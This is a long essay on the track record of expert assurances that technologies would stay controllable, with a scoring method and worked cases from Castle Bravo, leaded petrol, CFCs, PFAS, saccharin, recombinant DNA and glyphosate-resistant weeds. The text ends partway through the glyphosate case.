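# The track record of expert assurances that new technologies would stay controllable

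## What an assurance of control is and how to score one

An assurance of control is a public statement, made on a known date by someone with expertise or authority, that some measure will prevent a technology's harm or keep it within stated limits. Engineers, company executives, ministers and scientific committees have given such assurances about chemicals, reactors, trading models, laboratory organisms and software, and AI developers give them now. Some were right and some were badly wrong, and knowing the proportions would help people decide how much weight to give a new one. Working out those proportions requires a rule for what counts as an assurance and a rule for scoring it.

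Experts have long given such assurances. In 1833 the contractor who ran the Paris sewage dump at Bondy began draining its liquid into a well that went deeper than the city's drinking wells. Cholera had struck the year before, and the Prefect of Police immediately closed the new well and ordered an inquiry. *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (Fressoz, 2007) recounts that the city's health council replied, on rather doubtful geological evidence, that water in the deep layers ran like a torrent and would carry the filth far away.

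That reply has three of the four parts an assurance needs: a speaker (the health council), a hazard (foul drinking water and another epidemic) and a means of control (the underground current). It seems to lack a time period, and without one it is hard to name a day on which the council could have been proved right.

In June 1986, after rain from the Chernobyl cloud had left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, the British agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last three weeks. The last restrictions ended in 2012, according to *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026). Because the ministry had named a period, everyone could see by mid-July that the prediction was wrong. Whether the ban kept people from eating contaminated lamb is a separate claim that would need its own entry.

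Some similar statements don't belong in the count. A company can fully keep a promise to act, such as spending a certain sum on safety, and the harm can still happen. A slogan such as "clean and safe" names no hazard, so nothing can refute it. A forecast of benefits can fail without anyone getting hurt.

### Four scores and five facts

An assurance held if the hazard had a real chance to cause harm during the stated period and any harm stayed within the stated limits. It partly held if the harm modestly exceeded those limits, or if one of several named hazards escaped control. It failed, and counts as a false reassurance, if the harm the speaker had ruled out occurred. It is undecided if the period has not ended, if the evidence is seriously disputed, or if the technology never went into use and so had no chance to cause harm.

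A bare score throws away most of what one would want to know, so five facts go beside it.

Scoring an assurance includes checking whether anyone had tested the claim. The physicists who advised on the Cumbrian sheep had experiments showing that soil binds caesium and keeps it out of the grass. But those experiments used alkaline clay, and in the acid peat of the Cumbrian uplands caesium keeps circulating. With a new technology there may be no relevant test at all. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, points out that a new technology has no accident statistics, and he wants to distinguish clearly between probabilities that experts have estimated and probabilities that come from observed frequencies.

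Scoring an assurance also involves asking whether anyone warned at the time. The sheep farmers did, telling the government's scientists that fencing in animals used to roaming would ruin the experiments. But a warning proves little by itself. Hansson recalls a 1969 letter in *Nature* cautioning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, so the letter was a false alarm, meaning a warning of harm that later evidence showed to be unfounded. Warnings can also change the outcome. Fressoz argues that what people dismiss as resistance to progress did a good deal to make nineteenth-century technologies safer, so an assurance may hold partly because some people did not accept it.

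The speaker's stake and the speaker's belief need separate entries. A wrong assurance is evidence about expert judgment if the speaker believed it, and about candour if the speaker knew better. Usually only private papers show what the speaker believed, and where there are none, the entry for belief should stay blank.

The last question in scoring an assurance is how long it took to find out whether it was right. Some hazards appear within hours, while others may take years. When vaccination reached France in 1800, the physician Marcus Herz objected that two years' experience was far too little and that even 100,000 trials could not settle the matter, because he was worried about slow effects. He wanted eight or ten years of observation first, and a full generation before anyone made the practice universal.

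### A worked case: Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen device, code-named Bravo, on the reef of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, as the first shot of a test series called Operation Castle. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) reconstructs the decision to fire from the records of the military task force that ran the tests. The account is not independent, because Kunkle and Ristvet wrote it for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device. However, the documents it reprints include evidence both for and against the task force.

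At a command briefing at midnight before the shot, the officers discussed the inhabited atoll of Rongelap by name and judged that no fallout should reach it. They treated the radioactive cloud as a cylinder standing over the reef and worked out where the winds would carry each particle as it sank at about 5,000 feet an hour. They assumed that debris that rose into the stratosphere would stay up for more than twelve hours and by then would be too thin and too decayed to hurt anyone. As safety margins, they counted twelve hours of fallout where experience suggested six, allowed for finer particles than earlier studies had, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10.

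| | Before the shot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | about 6 megatons most likely, 15 as an upper limit | 15 megatons |
| Source of the fallout | a cylinder 15 miles wide | a cloud about 100 miles wide |
| Inhabited atolls | no harmful fallout | about 665 islanders overexposed |
| Closed sea area | 57,000 square miles | later enlarged to 570,000 |

Sources differ a little on the expected yield. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives 6 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives roughly five to six. Kunkle and Ristvet make a good case against the usual story that the fallout resulted from the bomb's yield being far larger than expected. On 18 February the designers had sent the task force an upper limit of 15 megatons, which was "not expected" but which safety planning should allow for. A later 7-megaton shot in the series also produced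 a huge cloud, 45 miles across within ten minutes, and every Castle shot at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap. Fallout from a Bravo of the expected yield would probably have reached the islanders too.

The mistake was an assumption about the cloud, which none of the added margins addressed. Pulverised coral, in grains up to half a millimetre across, fell quickly out of the cloud's broad stratospheric head, and within five hours potentially lethal fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

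Strictly speaking the midnight forecast was not an assurance of control, because it was secret. The public knew only that there would be tests in the Pacific that year. Had it been public it would score as failed, and the five facts are unusually easy to fill in:

- The planners had one comparable test to go on, the 10.4-megaton Mike shot of 1952. Monitors could account for only about 5 percent of its debris, and the planners took too much comfort from that.
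- There was a warning of sorts. Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling of Mike's cloud from the air, reported in July 1953 that fallout might have come from its stratospheric part.
- The stake was large. Washington wanted a deliverable hydrogen bomb quickly, and with budgets shrinking, the planners had instructions to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. Before Mike, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship.
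- The officers appear to have believed the forecast, since 28 Americans were on a nearby island that the fallout reached.
- The answer took five hours.

The public assurance came a month later. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss (1954), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, denied that the testing had ever been "out of control" and reported that doctors looking after the 236 evacuated islanders "anticipate no illness". This assurance has all the parts, though loosely stated. The hazard is radiation sickness among the evacuees, the means are evacuation and medical care, and the period is open-ended. The assurance failed, and the National Security Archive describes the health effects on the people of Rongelap as severe. It rested on one month of observation, and Strauss's agency was responsible for the tests and answerable for the accident.

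It is harder to say what Strauss believed. He had visited the islanders and thought them "well and happy". He also blamed a shift in the wind, but the task force's command contradicted this in a message to Washington nine days later. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that he may have relied on an early briefing that put the heavy fallout in a strip only 20 miles wide.

The closed zone was drawn mainly for secrecy and not to hold fallout in, so it should not be scored as a containment measure that failed. The task force's records show that its main purpose was to keep foreign ships from gathering data on the explosions. A separate wedge-shaped sector, redrawn for each shot according to the winds, marked where dangerous fallout might go. Twenty-three fishermen on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, came home contaminated. Strauss said the boat "must have been well within the danger area", while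 the National Security Archive places it 14 miles outside. He also told the public that the zone marked a hazard to shipping, so a reader of his statement could fairly have taken it for a safety boundary.

### Checking the words

Strauss's statement also shows how a quotation can change meaning when it loses its context. Waldman, drawing on a book from 1962, quotes him as saying that radioactivity from short- and long-range fallout would "decrease rapidly after the tests", and offers this as an example of official dismissiveness toward Japanese fears. In the original text, those words refer to a small rise in background radiation at some places inside the continental United States. Scoring Waldman's version would attribute to Strauss a much broader assurance, covering all fallout, than the one he gave.

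Famous lines are often even harder to score. "God himself could not sink this ship", about the *Titanic*, comes from a passenger's recollection of what an unnamed deckhand said. The better version to score is from the trade journal *The Shipbuilder*, which wrote in 1911 that the ship's watertight doors made her "practically unsinkable", because it has a date, a means of control and a qualifier. Strauss is best known for saying that electricity would be "too cheap to meter". In September 1954 he said this was "not too much to expect" for the next generation, but that was a forecast of benefits rather than an assurance of control.

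So only a dated statement with a traceable source gets a score, and any qualification the speaker attached goes into the record with it.

### From single cases to rates

Some assurances come with a probability, which lets us check the speaker's calibration, or how closely their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated speaker gives many assurances at 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten should hold. Hansson notes that psychologists have found people tend to be overconfident in their own probability estimates, but he adds that nobody knows how much this distorts professional risk analysis.

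The Brier score puts a figure on such forecasts. Take the probability the speaker gave to the harm, subtract 1 if the harm happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the cases. Lower is better. Suppose two experts each judge five technologies, and one of the five goes on to do harm. The first expert put the chance of harm at 1 percent every time:

(4 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 5 ≈ 0.196

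The second said 20 percent every time:

(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16

The second expert does better, even though the first was much closer to the truth in four cases out of five, because the score heavily penalizes near-certainty when it is wrong. But if no accident happens, a speaker who said "one in a thousand" and a speaker who said "one in a million" both get almost perfect marks, though the second claimed a thousand times more safety. Most assurances also include no number, which leaves only the tally of the four scores.

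A tally gives a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable past cases. That set is the reference class, and the rate depends heavily on who chooses it. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and Kunkle and Ristvet count Bravo as the only American test that caused prompt harm to civilians. That is 1 in 67, or about 1.5 percent. If the class includes only multi-megaton surface explosions up to and including Bravo, there are two cases, Mike and Bravo, and the rate is one in two. Both figures are valid because they answer different questions. Choosing a reference class is even harder for AI, which has few close precedents.

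The record is also subject to selection bias, which arises when cases come to notice because of how they turned out. A failed assurance leaves victims, lawsuits, inquiries and eventually histories, so it is easier to find than one that held. Even precautions that work tend to be forgotten. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at Bravo, had insisted on spacing aircraft for a yield above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives, but it is not what people remember about the test. The remedy is to collect cases regardless of how they ended, as surveys of whole sets of warnings and approvals try to do.

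The same weapons programme also produced expert judgments that proved correct. Before Mike, oceanographers and engineers met in Chicago to consider whether the explosion might set off an undersea landslide and a tsunami. They decided the chance was too small to justify any major change to the test. Another study found no appreciable risk to the world's climate. Both judgments were right about Mike. In 1953 a naval weather officer warned that big explosions might seed typhoons. His colleagues disagreed, and observations during Castle supported them. The tsunami meeting takes up about two paragraphs of a 195-page history that is mostly about the fallout.

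## Industrial chemicals: leaded petrol, CFCs, PFAS and saccharin

The officers who fired the Bravo shot learned within five hours that they had misjudged the fallout. Misjudgments about chemicals usually take much longer to discover. The inventor of leaded petrol publicly vouched for its safety in 1924, and the US government did not act against the fuel on health grounds until nearly fifty years later.

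### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors' research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking". Knock, which happens when fuel burns too fast, was keeping carmakers from building more efficient engines. The new fuel went on sale in February 1923 as "ethyl" gasoline, a name that did not mention lead.

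Warnings about leaded petrol preceded its sale. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service to expect lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had looked into the danger. Midgley replied that they had given it serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to have no detectable lead. One of the Public Health Service's directors objected that running its own experiments might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data.

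The first deaths from leaded petrol were in factories. In late October 1924, men making the concentrated lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill among 49 workers. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts seven deaths at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton.

Midgley met the press on 30 October. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, blamed the injuries on workers who ignored instructions, and insisted that the petrol itself was safe. He said more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over a year with no reported ill effects. The assurance scored here is that dilution would protect the public from lead poisoning, with no time limit.

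A year without complaints is weak evidence about a poison that builds up slowly, and the only official study was not much better. The US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust fumes, and the day after Midgley's press conference it called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the study, and the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, had a contractual right to approve what the Bureau published. Critics also pointed out that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate.

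### The Kehoe rule

The companies suspended sales in May 1925, and on the 20th Cumming held a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, brought a calculation, which is in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He knew how much carbon monoxide city air contained, and he estimated that exhaust carried about 1.25 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide. At one part of the gas in 10,000, a man breathing 4,000 litres of street air over ten hours would take in:

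4,000 × (1/10,000) × 1.25 = 0.5 milligrams of lead

Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. His figure assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, and he acknowledged that some would stick in the muffler, but his argument was still more specific than anything Midgley had offered. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, added that lead poisoning is slow and rarely produces striking symptoms. She said you might control conditions inside a factory, but asked how you would control the whole country. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from a month earlier in which Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public and the government recognised the danger.

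DuPont's representative, W. F. Harrington, said that the company's factories could now make the compound safely. He had some evidence, since one plant had produced about 1.75 million pounds since July 1924 without a serious mishap, but a second, redesigned plant had run for only about six weeks. His claim needs its own entry, which remains undecided without the plants' later accident records.

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired to study the poisonings, said that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, distribution of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, opinions were no reason to give up something so useful. His position, that use should continue until someone demonstrates harm, became known as the Kehoe rule. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, wanted no sales until research had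 proved the product safe. But the critics had little data of their own. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, notes that most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from studies they had sponsored.

Cumming then appointed seven experts to investigate, and their study was good for its time. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had physicians examine 252 men in Ohio without telling the physicians which men had worked with leaded petrol. Chemists measured the lead in the men's faeces to gauge how much they had absorbed.

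| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

The drivers appeared healthy, and the garage workers had absorbed some extra lead but had no detectable symptoms. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled it.

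This statement was much more careful than Midgley's. The members wrote that the finding covered only about two years of exposure, that they had run out of time for a larger study, and that widespread use might create hazards they had not seen, including chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They asked that the research continue under the Surgeon General. All their subjects were adult men, so they had no evidence about children. Their finding may well have been correct, but widespread use did cause the kind of harm they had warned about.

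The Public Health Service would not pay for the follow-up, and the lead industry took over the work. Nriagu describes how the industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. Kehoe boasted that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe standards for lead. Critics therefore had to produce evidence of harm while the companies were paying for most of the research that could have found it.

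### What lead did

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson of the California Institute of Technology challenged the prevailing view that about half of the lead people took in was natural and that the total was safe. He estimated that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech's account. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol, reasoning that the law allowed it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would support the proposal in public. It also helped that lead ruined the catalytic converters new cars needed.

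Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* that blood lead fell after lead was removed from petrol in every country they examined. In the late 1970s, nearly 80 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s, under 5 percent did. Lead was also banned from house paint and plumbing in those years, among other changes, and in Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in petrol stayed the same. But it is hard to believe that paint and plumbing explain all of the decline across these countries.

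The 1925 examinations could not have detected the kind of harm that lead turned out to cause. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pools data on 1,333 children followed from birth or infancy. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and the next 10 micrograms with a loss of only 1.9 more. The steepest loss therefore came at levels where a child would seem well. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's people had enough lead in their blood to trigger action today. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

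Midgley's assurance failed. Kehoe's is not counted because it was a promise to act, but the industry did not keep it. Nriagu quotes an author who wrote as late as 1975 that the science did not support the idea of a public health hazard. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* reports that during New Zealand's phase-out in the 1990s, the additive maker Octel ran advertisements likening lead to alcohol, sugar and salt.

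The industry was largely lying about safety in its factories. After the Bayway deaths, the chairman of the companies' medical committee said that Standard Oil had spared no expense on safety. Kovarik quotes a confidential DuPont report saying that DuPont's own engineers had visited Bayway a month before the deaths and found the precautions "grossly inadequate". It is harder to say whether the industry was also lying about safety in the streets. Midgley may have sincerely believed that dilution removed the danger, but two years earlier he had admitted that nobody had measured it. Vouching for safety anyway seems worse than an honest mistake, even if it falls short of a lie.

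### CFCs

Midgley gave a much better assurance about his next big invention, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). He and his colleagues developed them to replace the gases used in 1920s refrigerators, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people when they leaked. In 1930 he presented a CFC to the American Chemical Society by inhaling it and then blowing out a candle, to support his claim that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable.

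That assurance held. It covered two hazards that were quick and easy to test for, and the developers had tested for them using animals and candles. Decades of use in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans then provided ample opportunity to observe either hazard. Some people did die from deliberately sniffing aerosol propellants, but the assurance covered only ordinary use.

Nobody in 1930 was asking about the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape. Hardly anything near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone:

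Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. The gas hardly reacts with anything, which made it both safe in a kitchen and dangerous in the stratosphere. More tests with guinea pigs and candles would only have made Midgley more confident.

After 1974 the industry faced an identified hazard, and it gave a different kind of assurance. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it stressed that no one had measured any ozone loss and that the predictions came from uncertain models. Kehoe had taken almost exactly the same position. DuPont was right that the models were uncertain, and for some years it was also right that no one had measured a loss. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual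 loss of about 7 percent. Its estimate rose to more than 16 percent in 1979 and fell to only 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

Calling a harm "unproven" only describes the evidence, but it becomes an assurance when a company gives it as the reason why carrying on is safe. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still wrote to US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. Later that month a scientific panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

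So the later assurance failed. Unlike the lead industry, DuPont kept its promise, but it took fourteen years, and the CFCs already in the air will stay there for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) projected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. The industry's doubts were probably honest in the 1970s, but it is much harder to believe that they still were by 1988.

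### PFAS

PFAS are a large family of fluorine compounds that repel water and grease and barely break down. Manufacturers have used them in nonstick pans, stain-resistant carpets and waterproof clothing since the mid-twentieth century. According to Undark (2023), the early producers, 3M and DuPont, promoted them as a miracle of modern science. That slogan is too vague to score, but DuPont made a claim specific enough to judge in a 1991 press release. The company said that C8, a PFAS used to make Teflon and now usually called PFOA, had no known toxic or ill effects in people at the levels detected.

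*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared once-secret industry documents on PFAS with the health research published in the same years. According to TIME's (2023) summary of the findings, both companies had preliminary evidence of the dangers in the 1960s and broadly knew of them by 1970. The public did not learn of the toxicity until the late 1990s.

The documents differ in how much they prove. In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist reported that low doses of Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers, and advised handling the materials with extreme care. By 1970 a DuPont laboratory had found C8 highly toxic when inhaled. Both findings were reasons to worry, but neither showed harm to people at everyday levels, and a company could have seen both and still been honestly unsure. Around 1980 the companies learned that two of eight pregnant women who had worked with C8 had babies with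 birth defects. Eight births are far too few to establish a cause, but the finding was reason enough to tell the other workers, which DuPont did not do.

The press release was worded so narrowly that the animal studies don't flatly contradict it. But it would still have led readers to think that DuPont had looked and found nothing to worry about, which the company had good reason to know was false. In 2005, without admitting liability, DuPont agreed to pay about $16.5 million to settle US government allegations that it had withheld information about the chemical's risks.

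The assurance was also factually wrong. In 2012 a panel of epidemiologists, set up under a legal settlement with people living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia, reported probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans.

Whether DuPont was honest depends on what its files contained in 1991, not on what epidemiologists found later. A company can be wrong without being dishonest, as the CFC makers may have been in the 1970s, or can give a dishonest assurance that happens to be true. These files became public through lawsuits, so they come from companies already facing accusations, and lawyers had asked for the papers most likely to help their case. No comparable record exists for most manufacturers.

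### Saccharin

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had been in use since the late nineteenth century. Canadian government scientists later found bladder tumours in rats fed a diet of 5 percent saccharin, and in March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would ban the sweetener. American law prohibited food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose.

The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for the diet-food industry, responded with newspaper advertisements. It argued that people had used saccharin for generations with no sign of harm, and that a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. Readers had good reason to be sceptical. As with leaded petrol, an industry with a lot of money at stake was citing a lack of complaints, and bladder cancer, like lead poisoning, can take a long time to appear. Another Canadian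 study that year found more bladder cancer among men who used artificial sweeteners.

Better evidence supported the industry, though. British researchers had already studied diabetics, who use a lot of saccharin, and found no excess deaths from bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban in November 1977, ordered more research and required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. In 1980 the US National Cancer Institute published a comparison of about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with nearly 6,000 other people, and saccharin users as a whole had no higher risk.

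Toxicologists later found that very large doses of sodium saccharin change a rat's urine so that solid particles form in it. The particles damage the lining of the bladder, and its constant regrowth leads to tumours. Human urine has a different make-up, and the particles do not form in it. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the warning label.

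The makers' assurance about saccharin held. Surveys of patients cannot exclude a very small risk, but the specific reason for fearing it has gone. Saccharin is among the "80 or so" alleged false alarms that the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined. The industry was defending its sales and may have been right by luck, but nothing suggests that it was hiding contrary results.

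### What four famous cases can support

In each of these disputes, the makers pointed to a record of use without known harm, and sales continued while the evidence was incomplete. Congress in effect applied the Kehoe rule to saccharin, and this worked out well partly by luck, because the sweetener was harmless. But saccharin was also easier to avoid, since shoppers could read the label and buy something else, whereas nobody could choose not to breathe exhaust. Scientists outside the industry also looked for harm straight away, with studies large enough to detect any substantial effect. The Surgeon General's committee had asked for much the same thing in 1926.

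Excluding Harrington's claim, which is undecided, two assurances held (CFCs as non-toxic and non-flammable, and saccharin) and three failed (leaded petrol, CFCs and ozone, and C8). This 60 percent failure rate can't be generalised to the chemical industry, because the cases were chosen for being famous, and three of the four substances are famous because they did enormous damage. About 100,000 chemicals are in commercial use, according to the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. Most have not been the subject of a scandal, which might mean that the assurances held, or only that nobody has studied them as closely as researchers eventually studied lead.

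## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA, engineered crops and laboratory containment

The scientists who developed recombinant DNA looked for possible harms almost as soon as the technique worked, unlike the makers of leaded petrol. Their assurance that they could contain the organisms they made is about the best example of an expert assurance that held.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They usually use enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism, then splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Bacteria copy the plasmid, including the foreign gene, and pass it on when they divide. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked whether the bacteria could escape and carry tumour genes into people.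 Berg could not rule this out, so he shelved the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as adding genes from animal tumour viruses to bacteria or giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers seem to have kept to this voluntary pause, but it couldn't show whether the danger was real. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the meeting that followed, as speaking of "concentric circles of ignorance". He asked how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting, and so without taking at least a small risk.

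That meeting took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The roughly 140 participants, most of them biologists, agreed that containment should be an essential part of designing any experiment, and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that they knew the estimates would be little more than intuition at first and expected to revise them. Some scientists thought even this was too cautious. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that people who believed in curing cancer ought "to accept some risk", even if five or ten people died.

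### The 1976 barriers

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. The rules combined physical barriers, graded P1 to P4, with biological ones, graded EK1 to EK3.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | limited access, and precautions against spray |
| P3 | safety cabinets, and air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards |
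| P4 | sealed cabinets, airlocks and showers |
| EK1 | K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| EK2 | a weakened strain, with at most 1 cell in 100 million able to keep the new DNA going outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people |

The NIH required higher levels of containment for experiments that seemed riskier, and it banned a few kinds outright. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred the first EK2 bacterial strain. It could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the human gut supplies too little of, and bile killed it. Britain drew up its own rules, which relied more on physical barriers, and the European Science Foundation recommended the British rules to its members, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes.

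This section assesses the assurance that containment barriers would keep recombinant organisms from infecting laboratory staff or the public. There was almost no direct evidence for it at the time, and some eminent biologists warned against relying on it. Erwin Chargaff, whose work had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, objected that nobody can call back a new form of life once it has been released.

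### Testing the feared hazard

British researchers fed the E. coli strain K-12 to volunteers and found that it disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. After decades in laboratories, the strain had lost several of the traits it would need to cause one.

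Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then ran an experiment close to the one everyone had feared. In a P4 laboratory, they put the whole genome of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours, into *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not catch the virus. The same DNA was infectious once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid, so the viral genes still worked. But the results, published in 1979, also showed that some constructs with two copies of the viral genome end to end could infect mice by injection, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics complained that supporters were playing this down.

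The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and within a few years most work with *E. coli* K-12 needed only ordinary precautions. By 1982 diabetics were injecting human insulin that engineered *E. coli* had made in industrial tanks.

The relaxation of containment rules is the best evidence on whether the barriers worked or there was never much to contain, and it suggests that the hazard was small. If P3 rooms and weakened strains had been holding back an epidemic, at least a few people should have fallen ill once thousands of laboratories stopped using them. Nobody has traced an outbreak to this work in the decades since. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake.

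But the hazard was small partly because researchers had chosen a feeble host, K-12, which was itself one of the barriers. The same genes in a vigorous pathogen might have been more dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus had made it kill even vaccinated mice. The NIH never relaxed its rules to the same extent for dangerous pathogens, so the later record provides little evidence about them. The assurance held for the work it mainly concerned, and the original fear of a cancer epidemic from K-12 was a false alarm. That false alarm did fairly little harm, causing a few years of delay and the building of some expensive laboratories.

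### Weeds and glyphosate

Engineered crops grow in open fields, so assurances about them have had to rest on biology rather than physical containment. Glyphosate, a weedkiller that Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974, blocks EPSPS, an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids. In 1996 farmers in the United States began planting crops engineered to survive glyphosate, so that they could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The obvious worry was that weeds would evolve to survive it too.

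Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues (1997), in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance*, thought this unlikely. All four worked for Monsanto, but they had real arguments:

- Farmers had used glyphosate heavily for more than twenty years, with no verified case of a weed evolving resistance in the field.
- It does not linger in the soil, so it does not go on killing susceptible seedlings after spraying.
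- Researchers who had deliberately tried to breed resistant plants, even by causing mutations, had had little success.
- Changes to the enzyme that kept glyphosate out also seemed likely to make the plant less fit.
- Making the resistant crops had taken complicated engineering that nature was unlikely to repeat.

Alcántara-de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty years of glyphosate-resistant crops and weeds*, report that the estimated frequency of resistant versions of the enzyme's gene was about 5 in 100 million, or one in 20 million. That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of weeds. Suppose a field has 100 weed seedlings per square metre, which is a million per hectare, and that one seedling in 20 million is resistant. There would then be one resistant plant for every 20 hectares, and farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of the new crops in 1996 alone:

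1,700,000 / 20 = 85,000 resistant plants

The spray would then kill nearly all of their competitors. The density is only an illustration, but any plausible figure gives a large number.

The estimate also covered only one route to resistance. Weeds have since evolved many others, including ones that leave the enzyme unchanged, and some populations have become strongly resistant through a combination of several weak mechanisms. The mutation experiments could not have revealed this. They used thale cress, a small laboratory plant, and Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues call it naïve to have treated that plant as a model for all weeds.

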